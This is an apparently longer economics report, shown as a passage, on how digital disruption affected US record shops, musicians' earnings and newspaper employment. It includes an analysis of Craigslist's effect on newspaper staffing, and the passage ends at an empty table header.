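The timing is harder to interpret because some of what looks like Napster's effect on record shops may be the effect of a legal settlement over CD pricing. In the 1990s the big music distributors withdrew promotional money from stores that advertised CDs below a minimum price, which helped record shops compete. The five largest distributors agreed to end this practice in 2000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges. Over the next three years, the share of music sales at discounters and other general stores rose from 40.8 percent to 52.8 percent.

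Online sellers and legal downloads mattered little at this stage. The internet's share of music sales rose from 2.4 percent in 1999 to 5.0 percent in 2003, while the share of general stores rose by 14.5 percentage points. Downloads probably hurt the shops much more after 2005, but EMSI's figures don't separate their effect from that of file sharing or the 2008 recession.

Record shops may have delayed the job losses by selling other goods. The Census Bureau's *2002 Economic Census* shows that their total sales fell by only 1.9 percent between 1997 and 2002, before adjusting for inflation, although their share of music sales fell by more than a quarter. The number of shops fell by 14 percent and employment by 6 percent. In January 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Record Retailers Face Music, Plan Closures* reported that shops were selling toys and CD storage cases well, but that hundreds of stores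 would soon close after an 11 percent fall in album sales. About 1,200 closed over the next two years.

Some specialist shops have survived. The number of independent record shops in the UK rose from 339 in 2013 to 461 in 2023, according to Official Charts' *Number of independent record shops in UK reaches 10-year high* (2024). The number of all stores selling music fell from 10,391 to 2,486 over the same decade, so many general retailers evidently stopped selling it. Vinyl helped the independents, at least in the US, where annual vinyl album sales grew from under 1 million in 2005 to more than 13 million, according to Retail Dive. Video-rental shops had no comparable product, and US video rental lost 98 percent of its jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industries with employment decreases from 2000 to 2024* (2025).

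### More musicians, lower average pay

While record sales were falling, the number of US musicians, singers and related workers rose from about 200,000 in 2000 to almost 280,000 in 2016, according to Waldfogel's analysis of the American Community Survey, a large household survey. Using the same survey, the Census Bureau reports only 128,001 for 2021. The pandemic is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two counts probably define the occupation differently.

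Tax records also show growth, although they combine music with writing, film and other creative work. The number of self-employed people in these fields rose from about half a million in 1997 to about a million in 2016. Their total earnings rose from about $16 billion to $24 billion, while average earnings fell from about $30,000 to $24,000 after inflation. The average had stopped falling by 2009, before streaming became the main source of recorded-music revenue. These earnings appear to be receipts before expenses, so musicians whose recording costs fell may have kept a larger share of them.

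Cheaper production and distribution made much of this growth possible. Musicians who wanted a large audience used to need a record company to pay for recording and get their albums into shops and onto the radio. Home software cut the cost of recording, and iTunes and then streaming services gave almost anybody a way to reach listeners. The number of new songs released each year more than tripled. Spotify alone added nearly a million songs in 2017.

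If three times as many new songs share the same revenue, the average song earns a third as much, and revenue from recorded music was falling. Record companies are poor at predicting hits, so some newcomers' songs that they would once have turned down became popular and competed with those of established artists. Manso (2022), in *Comment on "Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets"*, points out that new products may succeed by taking sales from old ones. He raises this as a problem for measuring what consumers gained, but it also lowers the earnings of artists who lose listeners.

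Waldfogel cautions that average earnings can fall without any individual earning less. Suppose the half-million people who were self-employed in 1997 went on earning a total of $16 billion. The half-million newcomers would share the other $8 billion, or $16,000 each, bringing the overall average down to $24,000. But the totals would be the same if everyone's earnings had fallen. Part-time work could also lower the average, since the data cover yearly earnings rather than hourly pay.

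The distribution of earnings is some evidence that newcomers pulled down the average. In the household survey, earnings at the middle and near the top of each creative occupation stayed roughly stable, while earnings near the bottom fell substantially. Musicians did better than the average suggests. If there are 40 percent more musicians and median earnings are unchanged, 40 percent more people earn at least that amount.

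This evidence isn't conclusive, though. People near the bottom earn so little that a fall in their pay cannot lower the average much, so part of the decline must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the very highest earners. The survey also samples different people each year, so it cannot show whether someone who was a full-time musician in 2000 was earning less by 2016 or had left the profession.

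Manso suggests that people who try music briefly and then leave also lower the average. It now costs little to record a song and find out whether anyone wants to hear it. Most who try will fail, but their low earnings still count in the year they tried. Studies of entrepreneurs at a single point in time had found that they earned less than employees. In earlier research, Manso followed the same people over time and found that starting a business paid off once he took into account that they could quit and return to a salaried job. Trying music may pay off in the same way, but neither economist has data that follow musicians from year to year. Manso also warns that streaming services may favour artists who are already successful, since a place on a Spotify playlist makes a song more likely to succeed.

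### Income from concerts

US recorded-music revenue fell by two-thirds after inflation between 1999 and 2015, yet musicians' total earnings rose over roughly the same period. Much of the increase must have come from work other than selling records, and concerts are the most likely source.

Household surveys and tax records don't separate concert fees from royalties or teaching, so the evidence is indirect. The closest official category covers performing companies, spectator sports, promoters and agents. Excluding independent artists, employment in this category grew 56 percent, from about 293,000 in 1999 to 457,000 in 2016, according to figures in Waldfogel. This growth is consistent with more spending on live events, but the total also includes the staff of sports teams.

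It is also unclear who gained. The survey's earnings figures include concert fees, and median earnings stayed about the same, which suggests that for most musicians any extra concert income only replaced what they had lost elsewhere. Promoters and ticket sellers were in a strong position to take a share. Fox reports that by 2005 Clear Channel alone generated about 70 percent of US concert revenue, and that Ticketmaster had exclusive contracts with most major venues.

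## Newspaper advertising and newspaper jobs since 1990

US newspapers employed about 459,000 people in 2000, nearly five times as many as record shops and the sound-recording industry combined. By 2025 they employed about 82,000. Both newspaper figures are yearly averages from a federal series on FRED that includes self-employed people. Advertisers paid for most of the jobs in 2000, when they provided more than four-fifths of newspapers' revenue and readers provided the rest.

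### Advertising revenue

Newspapers earned $48.7 billion from advertising in 2000, according to the Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (Barthel, 2023). Advertising revenue fell 9 percent in 2001, recovered to a record $49.4 billion in 2005, then fell to $25.8 billion by 2010 and an estimated $9.8 billion by 2022. The advertising group WPP put the total at $8.2 billion for 2025 and expected $7.8 billion in 2026, with only $594 million of it from print, according to the Courier-Herald, a Washington State newspaper. Adjusted for inflation, advertising revenue was 91 percent lower in 2025 than in 2000.

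The record advertising revenue of 2005 had a tenth less purchasing power than the revenue of 2000, because consumer prices had risen 13 percent. A publisher who did not adjust for inflation would have seen no lasting damage ten years after the internet opened to commerce.

After inflation, revenue from readers fell much less than advertising revenue. Subscriptions and single-copy sales brought in $10.5 billion in 2000 and $11.6 billion in 2022, a real decline of about a third. Since 2020, readers have paid newspapers more than advertisers have.

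The totals for recent years are less reliable. A trade association reported the industry's totals until 2012. Since then Pew has estimated them by applying the yearly changes at publicly traded newspaper companies to the whole industry, and by 2022 only four such companies remained.

### The pace of job loss

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 411,800 newspaper jobs in January 2001 and 205,736 in January 2014, a drop of almost exactly half. The pace of the decline varied widely over that period.

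| Period | Change in jobs | Change per year | Halving time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1990 – Jan 2001 | −8.5% | −0.8% | 83 years |
| Jan 2001 – Jan 2002 | −5.2% | −5.2% | 13 years |
| Jan 2002 – Jan 2007 | −9.3% | −1.9% | 36 years |
| Jan 2007 – Jan 2008 | −4.6% | −4.6% | 15 years |
| Jan 2008 – Jan 2010 | −23.5% | −12.5% | 5 years |
| Jan 2010 – Jan 2016 | −29.3% | −5.6% | 12 years |
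| 2016 – 2025 | −54.6% | −8.4% | 8 years |

The table combines three sources. The first row uses a monthly sample survey of employers and starts from the June 1990 peak. The next five rows use a fuller count from employers' unemployment-insurance records. The two differ by less than 2 percent for January 2001, so the change of source matters little there. The last row uses the yearly series on FRED. In that series, the decline from 2010 to 2016 was 6.3 percent a year rather than the table's 5.6 percent, so the later acceleration is a little smaller than it appears in the table.

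*The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, an article in the newsletter ReportEarth, reports a preliminary count of 78,800 newspaper jobs in December 2025, 8 percent fewer than a year earlier and 82 percent fewer than in 1990. The count predates the Washington Post's layoffs of more than 300 journalists in early 2026.

### Job cuts in recessions

Newspapers lost about 79,000 jobs in the two years from January 2008, which was 38 percent of all the jobs they lost in the 13 years from January 2001 to January 2014.

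Other media industries give a rough idea of how much the recession contributed. Over the same two years, television broadcasters cut 8 percent of their jobs, radio broadcasters 15 percent, magazine publishers 18 percent, and publishers of directories and mailing lists 23 percent. Television also depended on advertising but had lost much less of it to the internet. If newspapers would have lost the same 8 percent from the recession alone, the recession explains about a third of their decline. The true share may be higher, because newspapers relied on advertisements for jobs, houses and cars, and in a recession employers hire less and people buy fewer houses and cars.

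Later job figures are stronger evidence of lasting damage from the internet. By January 2016 television had slightly more jobs than in January 2008, while newspapers had lost a further 29 percent of their jobs since 2010.

Newspapers had also cut jobs in earlier recessions without restoring them later. In 1991 advertising revenue fell 6 percent, and between June 1990 and December 1991 employment fell 5 percent. Revenue then grew 60 percent by 2000, but employment fell another 4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Weekday circulation fell by a tenth during the 1990s, so the revenue growth probably came from higher advertising prices, which required no extra staff. After 2001, advertising revenue again returned to its earlier dollar level within five years, but the jobs did not come back. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, average employment fell 17 percent.

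Newspapers lost just under 1 percent of their jobs a year in the 1990s and about 2 percent a year from 2002 to 2007. With the 1990s as a baseline, the internet added at most about one percentage point a year to the later losses, unless employment would otherwise have grown.

### How soon jobs followed revenue

Publishers cut jobs soon after revenue dropped. In the Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 51111* (the official code for newspaper publishers), quarterly revenue fell from $11.7 billion in the last quarter of 2007 to $8.2 billion in the last quarter of 2010. Nearly half of that fall came by the last quarter of 2008. Employment also fell over those three years, and half of its fall came by February 2009, two or three months later.

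But the cuts were initially smaller than the loss of revenue. This table compares employment with revenue from advertisers and readers, adjusted for US consumer price inflation.

| | Advertising, current dollars | Advertising and reader revenue after inflation, change since 2000 | Jobs | Change in jobs since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $48.7bn | | 459,000 | |
| 2005 | $49.4bn | −10% | 396,000 | −14% |
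| 2007 | $45.4bn | −22% | 364,000 | −21% |
| 2009 | $27.6bn | −49% | 294,000 | −36% |
| 2010 | $25.8bn | −52% | 267,000 | −42% |
| 2015 | $20.4bn | −62% | 201,000 | −56% |
| 2019 | $12.9bn | −73% | 145,000 | −68% |
| 2022 | $9.8bn | −79% | 106,000 | −77% |

Inflation-adjusted revenue took between nine and ten years to halve, and employment took 13. By this measure, employment lagged revenue by three to four years, although the first job cuts came within months.

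By 2009 revenue had fallen by about half but employment by only 36 percent. Employment equals labour's share of revenue times revenue, divided by average pay (L = sR/w), so if average pay kept pace with prices, labour's share must have risen by about a quarter. Publishers presumably paid for this out of their profits, which they could do for a few years. By 2022 the declines in revenue and employment were nearly equal again.

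This close match depends partly on Pew's estimates. Newspaper revenue fell by 65 percent after inflation between 2007 and 2022 based on the Census Bureau's totals, and by 73 percent based on Pew's figures. Employment fell by 71 percent. The lost revenue is large enough to explain most of the lost jobs on either measure, but not all of them on the Census Bureau's.

Advertisers were much slower than publishers to respond to the web. The web opened to commerce in 1995, but newspapers' advertising revenue did not begin its lasting decline until 2006 in nominal dollars, or until after 2000 when adjusted for inflation. Newspapers had lost little revenue for most of the period between the web's arrival and the halving of newspaper employment.

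### Halving times from different starting dates

The yearly series on FRED covers the whole period with one definition, so halving times from different starting years are directly comparable.

| Starting year | Jobs at the start | Years until half were gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 490,600 | 22 |
| 2000 | 459,000 | 13 |
| 2005 | 395,600 | 10 |
| 2010 | 266,600 | 9 to 10 |
| 2015 | 201,100 | 8 |

The time it takes newspaper employment to halve keeps getting shorter, even though newspapers now lose fewer jobs each year. They lost about 14,000 a year between 2010 and 2016 and about 7,600 a year between 2020 and 2025, but the later losses were a larger percentage of a much smaller total.

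Extrapolating from recent data would have produced large errors in both directions. In January 2007, the average pace of the previous five years implied that newspaper employment would halve in 36 years, but it halved in nine and a half. In January 2010, the pace of the previous two years implied a halving in just over five years, but it took nine or ten. The first extrapolation did not account for a recession that was less than a year away, and the second extended the recession's pace into the future.

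### Newsrooms and other departments

Newspapers at first protected their newsrooms. Pew Research Center's count of newspaper reporters, editors, photographers and camera operators rose from 71,640 in 2004 to 74,410 in 2006. Employment in other departments, including printing, delivery, advertising sales and administration, fell by about 7 percent over the same two years. We calculated this decline by subtracting Pew's newsroom count from total newspaper employment.

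The recession ended this protection. Between 2008 and 2010, newsroom employment fell by 22 percent and total newspaper employment by 21 percent. From 2004 to 2020, newsrooms lost 57 percent of their jobs and other departments lost about 73 percent, so the newsroom share of newspaper staff rose from 18 percent to 26 percent.

Part of the delay in newsroom cuts may be a statistical effect. Each year's newsroom estimate combines three years of survey data, so a sudden fall shows up late and looks more gradual. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because if the newsroom figures run 18 months late, total newspaper employment still fell more over the matching period, by about 63 percent compared with 57 percent in newsrooms.

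Publishers had reasons to cut jobs outside the newsroom first. One printing plant can serve several papers, and a publisher can hire an outside printer without readers noticing much. Fewer advertisements and printed copies also mean less work for the people who sell and process ads and for delivery drivers. Reporters, however, produce what readers pay for, and readers' payments became more important as advertising shrank. The available counts don't separate printing from sales or delivery, so they don't show which shrank first. Some printing jobs also moved to printing companies rather than disappearing.

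Newsrooms no longer seem to have much protection from job cuts. Newspapers lost 7,000 jobs in 2023, about a third of them in newsrooms, according to an account by Poynter, a journalism institute, of research by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. Medill's 2024 report found that newspapers had cut 60 percent of their journalist positions since 2005, according to Northern Public Radio's *As newspapers close across the U.S., study finds Illinois is hard hit* (2024). That implies newsrooms had close to 30 percent of the remaining jobs, so their share of the losses was at least as large as their share of the staff.

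Until recently, most newspaper job cuts happened at papers that stayed open, so a count of closures would have missed most of the losses. Between the first quarters of 2001 and 2007, the number of newspaper workplaces fell by less than 1 percent, from 9,310 to 9,261, while employment fell by 14 percent. By the third quarter of 2016, workplaces were down 18 percent from early 2001 and employment was down 58 percent. The average workplace had shrunk from 44 people to 23.

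### Fewer workers for the same revenue

Falling advertising revenue explains the newspaper job cuts of 2008 and 2009 well. Software was probably not replacing staff on a large scale, since output per hour fell by 15 percent between 2000 and 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Information*.

It then rose 63 percent by 2024. Newspaper revenue was $22.2 billion in 2020 and $22.4 billion in 2024, but employment fell by a quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output for Information* gives almost the same two amounts for the value of newspapers' output. Inflation accounts for much of the gap between revenue and employment, since flat dollar revenue buys less labour when pay rises with prices. After inflation, revenue fell by about 17 percent. Employment fell more than that, so either labour's share of revenue also fell or pay rose faster than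 prices.

This looks like the substitution channel, but the new technology doesn't have to be writing or editing software. Digital advertisements don't require press operators or delivery drivers, and their share of newspapers' advertising revenue grew from 17 percent in 2011 to 48 percent in 2022. Hiring outside printers also raises measured productivity, because the publisher's own hours fall while the value of the papers it sells does not. The closure of small papers with low revenue per worker would also raise average productivity. These statistics can't separate the three causes.

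### Did online publishing replace the lost jobs?

In raw numbers, job gains in online publishing offset more than three-quarters of the newspaper jobs lost between January 2007 and September 2016. Newspapers lost about 180,000 jobs, while "Internet publishing and web search portals" gained about 140,000, rising from 67,000 to 206,000.

But many of these jobs were at search companies and had little in common with newspaper work. Search engines also competed with newspapers for advertising, and some of the growth in this category may have resulted from newspapers' losses.

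The definition also changed in January 2007. The older category, "Internet publishing and broadcasting", had 36,566 jobs in December 2006, and the new one had 66,634 a month later. Joining the two series therefore produces an increase of about 30,000 online jobs that comes from the reclassification.

Newspapers lost about 55,000 jobs between January 2001 and December 2006. Online publishing offset none of these losses, because it had a net loss of about 15,000 jobs over the same period, after the dot-com boom collapsed. Online publishers had done most of their early hiring in the late 1990s, when newspaper employment was nearly stable.

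New local news websites are too few to replace the jobs newspapers have lost. Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) identified 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026. Even if each had ten employees, which would be a lot for a new local site, together they would employ fewer than 3,000 people. Newspapers lost about 31,000 jobs between 2021 and 2025.

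### Where newspaper workers went

There is little evidence on what happened to the people who lost newspaper jobs. The FRED Blog's *Employment in print media* compares employment in newspapers and digital publishing and finds no sign of "a large-scale switch of workers between media sectors." That evidence is indirect, because industry totals don't show where individual workers went. Thousands of reporters could have moved to websites without the totals showing it, and websites could have grown without hiring former newspaper workers.

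Other media companies that might have hired newspaper workers were shrinking too. Between January 2001 and September 2016, magazine publishers cut about 71,000 jobs, directory publishers 37,000, radio broadcasters 27,000, book publishers 25,000 and television about 4,000. Newspaper workers who wanted similar jobs therefore competed with people leaving those companies, and many must have left the industry or retired.

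Location was also an obstacle. The Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) finds that digital news sites are almost entirely in metropolitan areas, so a reporter at a small-town weekly would usually have had to move or work remotely to join one.

From 2002 to 2007 publishers could have shrunk their staff by 2 percent a year through attrition alone, because in most workplaces more than 2 percent of employees retire or change jobs each year. In 2008 and 2009 they cut about one job in eight each year, during a recession when workers had fewer reasons to quit, so layoffs and buyouts probably accounted for many more of the departures than before.

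These counts do not include what former newspaper workers earned afterwards, so the size of their losses is unknown, although it matters as much as the number of jobs lost. A press operator whose skills no other local employer needed may have lost far more than an advertising seller who moved to an internet company at the same pay.

### Closures in 2026

Newspapers are now closing at an unusually high rate. Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 170 closed between July 2025 and August 2026, leaving about 5,400, or 40 percent fewer than in 2004. The previous year's report counted 136 closures, up from 130 the year before, according to Poynter (2025). Some of the latest rise comes from a longer counting period. If the 170 closures cover 14 full months, the annual rate is about 146, up 7 percent from the previous report rather than 25 percent.

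The number of US counties without a local news source rose by 26, to 238, the largest one-year increase in at least five years. This count can rise sharply even when few people lose their jobs, because many of these counties had only one small paper. Closures were concentrated in a few places. Illinois alone lost 30 papers, more than a dozen of which Paddock Publications closed in June.

Small papers had little room to absorb higher costs. The price of newsprint rose nearly 18 percent over the year as US mills closed or switched to other products, and by April only one American producer was left. Analysts expected newspaper revenue to fall about 5 percent in 2026. Some owners wanted to retire and could not find a buyer.

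Three large publishers of daily newspapers, McClatchy, Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co., also made severe layoffs in late summer. USA Today Co. then announced a plan to cut yearly costs by $100 million after its third-quarter revenue fell 7.4 percent, according to Editor & Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* (2026).

Employment data are weaker evidence than closures that the industry's decline is accelerating. In FRED's yearly series, the annual decline in newspaper jobs grew from about 6 percent in 2021 to between 8 and 9 percent in 2024 and 2025, but in the monthly employer survey it was about 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. The decline has at least not slowed, 25 years after inflation-adjusted advertising revenue peaked.

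Dick Tofel, a news-industry consultant quoted by the Medill Local News Initiative, expects a "continued, slow bleed" unless there is a recession, which he thinks would quickly cause "an enormous number of failures". Newspapers cut jobs unusually fast in all four recessions since 1990, which supports him on the timing. The papers still open have much less advertising to lose than they had in 2008, but also far fewer staff to cut.

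## What Craigslist alone did to newspaper staffing

Economists can isolate the effect of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, on newspaper jobs because it opened in different cities in different years. They can compare papers that faced it with papers that did not, in the same year and the same national economy. Classified ads, which are short notices for jobs, housing and goods, brought in about 40 percent of US newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000, and Craigslist let people post most of them for free. Economists can't tell from national employment figures how many newspaper jobs the internet destroyed, because online advertising, the loss of readers and two recessions all hurt newspapers in the same decade.

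### City by city

Craig Newmark started Craigslist in San Francisco in 1995. It opened in nine more US markets in 2000, four each in 2001 and 2002, 16 in 2003, 30 in 2004 and 55 in 2005, according to *Repositioning and Cost-Cutting* (Seamans and Zhu, 2017). By 2008 it covered 331 US locations.

Craigslist carried no news and no display advertising, the larger ads that businesses place beside articles. A new local Craigslist site therefore took one source of revenue from a newspaper without giving readers another place to get news. Broadband, by contrast, drew away both readers and advertisers.

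The comparison between cities would be misleading if Craigslist had chosen places where newspapers were already in trouble. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021) found that Craigslist arrived earlier in counties with more people and more internet providers. Once they accounted for both, a newspaper's staff size, circulation and reliance on classifieds did not predict when Craigslist arrived. Deliberate targeting of weak newspapers is also less likely because Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, had little interest in profit. eBay, a minority shareholder, sued him for failing to maximise shareholders' returns.

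### The comparison

Djourelova, Durante and Martin followed more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010. In its simplest form, their method is a subtraction:

effect of Craigslist = (change in staff at papers with Craigslist) − (change in staff over the same years at papers without it)

Suppose papers in one group of cities go from 20 jobs to 17 after Craigslist opens, while similar papers elsewhere go from 20 to 18. The first group lost three jobs and the second lost two, so the estimated effect of Craigslist is a loss of one job. Subtracting the second group's loss removes the effect of anything that hit all papers equally, such as the growth of Google.

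Papers that depended heavily on classifieds should have suffered most. As a sign of dependence, the researchers used whether a paper had a classified-advertising manager in 2000. In a sample of 262 papers, those with such a manager had about three more pages of classifieds per issue, when the average was about eight. The full equation is

posts = paper effect + year effect + β × C + γ × C × M + controls

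where C is 1 once Craigslist has opened in the paper's county and 0 before, and M is 1 if the paper had a classified manager. Craigslist changes the number of posts by β at papers without a manager and by β + γ at papers with one. The controls include population and the number of internet providers.

### What counts as a job

The staff counts come from the yearbooks of Editor & Publisher, a trade magazine, which list people by name and title. Most of those listed are managers and editors, with some production and technical staff. Seamans and Zhu, who used the same yearbooks, had no count of reporters.

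The average paper listed 21.3 posts, held by 17.9 people. Together, the papers in the study listed about 25,000 people in a typical year, equal to roughly 6 percent of all US newspaper workers in 2000. A publisher could lay off reporters and delivery workers without changing these figures.

### How many posts papers cut

After Craigslist opened, the average paper listed about 1.2 fewer staff positions than it otherwise would have, a fall of 6 percent. Papers with a classified manager account for the loss. They lost about three more positions than papers without one, a difference equal to 14 percent of the average paper's total.

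The 14 percent figure is the difference in staffing change between papers with a manager and papers without one. Papers without a manager gained an estimated 0.3 posts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Papers with one therefore lost about 2.7 posts, or 13 percent of the average paper's staff. They lost a smaller percentage of their own posts because their staffs were larger than average.

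The 6 percent average loss is less certain than the gap between papers with and without a manager. About 45 percent of the papers never faced a local Craigslist site during the study. When the researchers left those papers out and compared only papers that Craigslist reached early with those it reached late, the average loss shrank to between 0.1 and 0.4 posts and was no longer statistically significant, but the gap remained. The summary of the published version, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), reports staff cuts only at newspapers "reliant on classified ads".

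Even the gap may overstate Craigslist's effect. Most local sites opened after 2004, so much of the follow-up period falls in 2008–10, when the recession reduced advertising for jobs, houses and cars everywhere. Papers that relied on classifieds would have suffered more than others even without Craigslist, and the 2021 equation has no term for this. *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2011) did let papers with classified managers follow their own national trend, because sites such as Monster.com were taking job ads across the country. Djourelova and her co-authors did find that staffing at papers with managers showed no unusual trend before Craigslist arrived, which supports a real effect but doesn't establish its size.

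The cuts reached every type of post in the yearbooks:

| Type of post | Average per paper | Extra loss at papers with a classified manager | Loss as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General management | 3.5 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Advertising management | 2.0 | 0.5 | 24% |
| News executives and editors | 10.6 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Other, mostly production and technology | 5.5 | 0.4 | 8% |

Some of the loss in advertising management is built into the method, since only a paper that had a classified manager could lose one.

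Among editors, those who covered politics fared worst. Their number fell by 0.15 per paper, or about one editor for every seven papers, from an average of 0.63. This category includes any editor with "city" or "local" in the job title. The researchers found no clear change for sports or entertainment editors, although the entertainment estimate is too imprecise to rule out a similar cut.

Changes in the newspapers' articles support the finding. In the 2021 version, mentions of local members of Congress and candidates fell by about 30 percent at papers that relied on classifieds, compared with other papers. Butts (2025), in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, an article from Stanford's business school, gives an average fall of 12 percent, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

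Craigslist had no clear effect on the number of newspapers through 2010, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 2 percent. The number of pages per issue didn't change either, so fewer editors were filling papers of the same length. Seamans and Zhu found that 93 of the 428 dailies in their data that had faced Craigslist, or about 22 percent, no longer published daily in 2014.

### How soon the cuts came

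Djourelova and her co-authors also estimated the effect separately for each year, from five years before a local Craigslist site opened to four years after. Before the site opened, the papers it would affect were not shrinking faster than others. After it opened, they lost jobs, and the loss grew over the next four years.

The data are too coarse to date the first cuts reliably even to the year. Each yearbook describes a paper's staff in the year before publication, so a cut could appear a year late. Because the effect grew over time, the 13 percent loss at papers with a classified manager, an average over all the years after Craigslist's entry, probably understates the loss by the fourth year. If those papers took four years to lose 13 percent of their posts, they lost about 3.4 percent a year, a pace that would halve staff in 20 years. These losses were in addition to any from other causes.

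Staffing may have fallen gradually in part because Craigslist took years to grow, so the pace does not prove that publishers were slow to react. Visits rose as soon as a local site opened and kept rising for several years, since more ads attracted more users, and the loss of newspaper advertising was probably growing too. Without yearly revenue figures for each paper, nobody can separate the time people took to switch to Craigslist from the time publishers took to cut staff.

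Evidence from Norway suggests that publishers can cut costs quickly. *How the Internet Changed the Market for Print Media* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2023) uses differences in when broadband became available to estimate its effect on newspapers. Revenue fell by almost 30 percent, but publishers kept profits from falling meaningfully by cutting staff or printing on smaller sheets. If costs had trailed revenue by several years, profits should have dropped. In the US, newspaper employment lagged revenue by three to four years.

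The Norwegian result covers all costs, though, not just staffing, and a publisher can cut spending on paper faster than it can shrink a newsroom. Broadband also drew readers away from newspapers directly, which Craigslist did not. Norwegian print circulation fell by 30 percent between 2000 and 2010. In an earlier version of the study, Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2020) attributed 40 percent of that fall, or about 12 percentage points, to internet adoption.

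### Prices and readers

Publishers changed their prices as well as their staffing. Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, compared papers with and without a classified manager after Craigslist opened. Seamans reports in *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* that papers with a manager cut their classified rates by 20.7 percent and raised subscription prices by 3.3 percent, and that their circulation fell by 4.4 percent and their display-ad rates by 3.1 percent.

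Classifieds made up about a third of newspapers' total revenue in 2000. For a paper with that share, a 20.7 percent cut in classified rates would reduce total revenue by about 7 percent, before counting the ads that moved to Craigslist.

Djourelova and her co-authors also found that circulation was down by about 4 percent at papers with a manager. Unlike Seamans and Zhu, they found no increase in subscription prices, and their estimates rule out a rise of more than about 2 percent. Their evidence on prices is probably better because they covered more papers and years and classified each paper by whether it had a manager in 2000. Seamans and Zhu classified papers by whether they had one in the current year, so a paper that lost its classified business might drop the post and switch groups.

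The teams also seem to disagree about staffing. In their 2017 study of 915 dailies, Seamans and Zhu found no significant average change in the number of editorial posts or of people holding them. But their margin of error includes a loss of about 10 percent, so the result is compatible with an average cut of 6 percent. Their data also stop in 2007, when many papers had faced Craigslist for only a year or two. They did not test separately for staff cuts at papers with a classified manager, where Djourelova and her co-authors found nearly all of the effect.

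Seamans and Zhu did find cost-cutting in markets with little racial diversity, which they took as a sign that readers had similar tastes. Papers there were more likely to give one editor several subjects and to buy stories from news agencies. This pattern was statistically significant only at papers whose owner had already faced Craigslist in another city. Those owners may have learned from the earlier case and reacted more decisively, but the group without that experience was also smaller, which makes an effect harder to detect.

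### How classified ads paid for news

Some editors who oversaw local government coverage lost their jobs because of Craigslist, even though it did no reporting of its own. Newspapers had sold classifieds, news, sport and display advertising in one package, and profits from the ads paid for reporting that cost more than it earned, which economists call a cross-subsidy. Craigslist separated classifieds from this package, so people could place an ad without also paying for journalism.

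Publishers then had to decide which reporting to keep. Butts writes that in-depth local political coverage cost much more to produce than sports or entertainment coverage, and that readers did not necessarily seek it out. Papers could still get national political stories from news agencies, but they needed their own staff to follow the local member of Congress.

The cuts seem to have driven readers away. Before Craigslist spread, 63 percent of newspaper readers in a large survey read the general news section and 34 percent read the classifieds. At papers that relied on classifieds, readership later fell among the kinds of people most likely to read general news, but the researchers found no such pattern among likely readers of classifieds. People therefore seem to have left because the news got worse, rather than because they no longer needed the ads. Surveys and browsing records showed no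 matching rise in their use of other news sources.

As papers lost readers, their display advertising became less valuable, which fits the 3.1 percent drop in display-ad rates. The loss of classifieds thus led to smaller losses in other parts of the business, which may have prolonged the staff cuts.

### How much of the national decline Craigslist explains

US newspaper employment fell by 42 percent between 2000 and 2010. Estimating Craigslist's share of that decline requires the large assumption that publishers cut reporters, drivers and press operators in the same proportion as the managers and editors listed in the yearbooks. The job losses that the study measured directly total only about 1,000, an average of 1.2 at each of the roughly 850 papers that faced Craigslist.

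| Assumption | Share of all newspaper jobs lost to Craigslist | Share of the 2000–10 decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 posts lost at the 55% of papers that faced Craigslist | 3% | 7% |
| Every paper lost the average 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Every paper lost 14%, as if all relied on classifieds | 14% | 33% |

The last row is close to an upper bound for 2010, because many papers never faced a local Craigslist site or did not rely heavily on classifieds. The true figure could still be higher than the one in the first row, because large city papers employed many of the industry's workers and were among the first to face Craigslist. Publishers may also have cut ordinary staff more deeply than managers, since a smaller department still needs a manager.

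Revenue estimates also suggest that Craigslist accounted for a modest share of newspapers' decline. Seamans and Zhu calculated that Craigslist saved buyers of classified ads $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007, in 2000 dollars. Newspapers' annual advertising revenue was about $11 billion lower in 2007 than in 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Even if half of the savings came in 2007, that $2.5 billion would be less than a quarter of the shortfall.

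At least two-thirds of the job losses up to 2010 therefore probably had other causes, including the recession, the loss of readers, and advertisers' move to Google and national sites for jobs and cars. The internet caused many of these losses too. Because these other causes affected papers everywhere, the comparison between cities mostly cancels them out and is little help in measuring them.

In a Poynter interview quoted in Slashdot's *Did Craigslist Really Kill the Newspaper Industry?*, Newmark said the idea that he sank an otherwise healthy business is overblown. He blames a loss of readers that began by the 1960s. National figures support his claim that Craigslist's role is exaggerated, but at papers that relied on classifieds, Craigslist still led to newsroom cuts within four years.

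## How long courts, licences and new business models took

Newspapers had no legal case against Craigslist, which copied nothing from them. Record companies had one against Napster, and court orders shut it down about two years after it opened, but US music revenue still fell in most years until 2015. Licensed streaming, which ended the decline, took hold only after revenue had fallen by more than half.

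### Music, from Napster to the Music Modernization Act

This table lists the main legal and commercial events with US recorded-music revenue in the last full year before each. The revenue figures are at retail prices and come from *Recording Media* (US Census Bureau, 2008) and Friedlander's *2011 Year-End Shipment Statistics*, except the 2017 figure, which is derived from the growth rate in RIAA (2019).

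| Event | Date | Revenue in the year before | Change since 1999 | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
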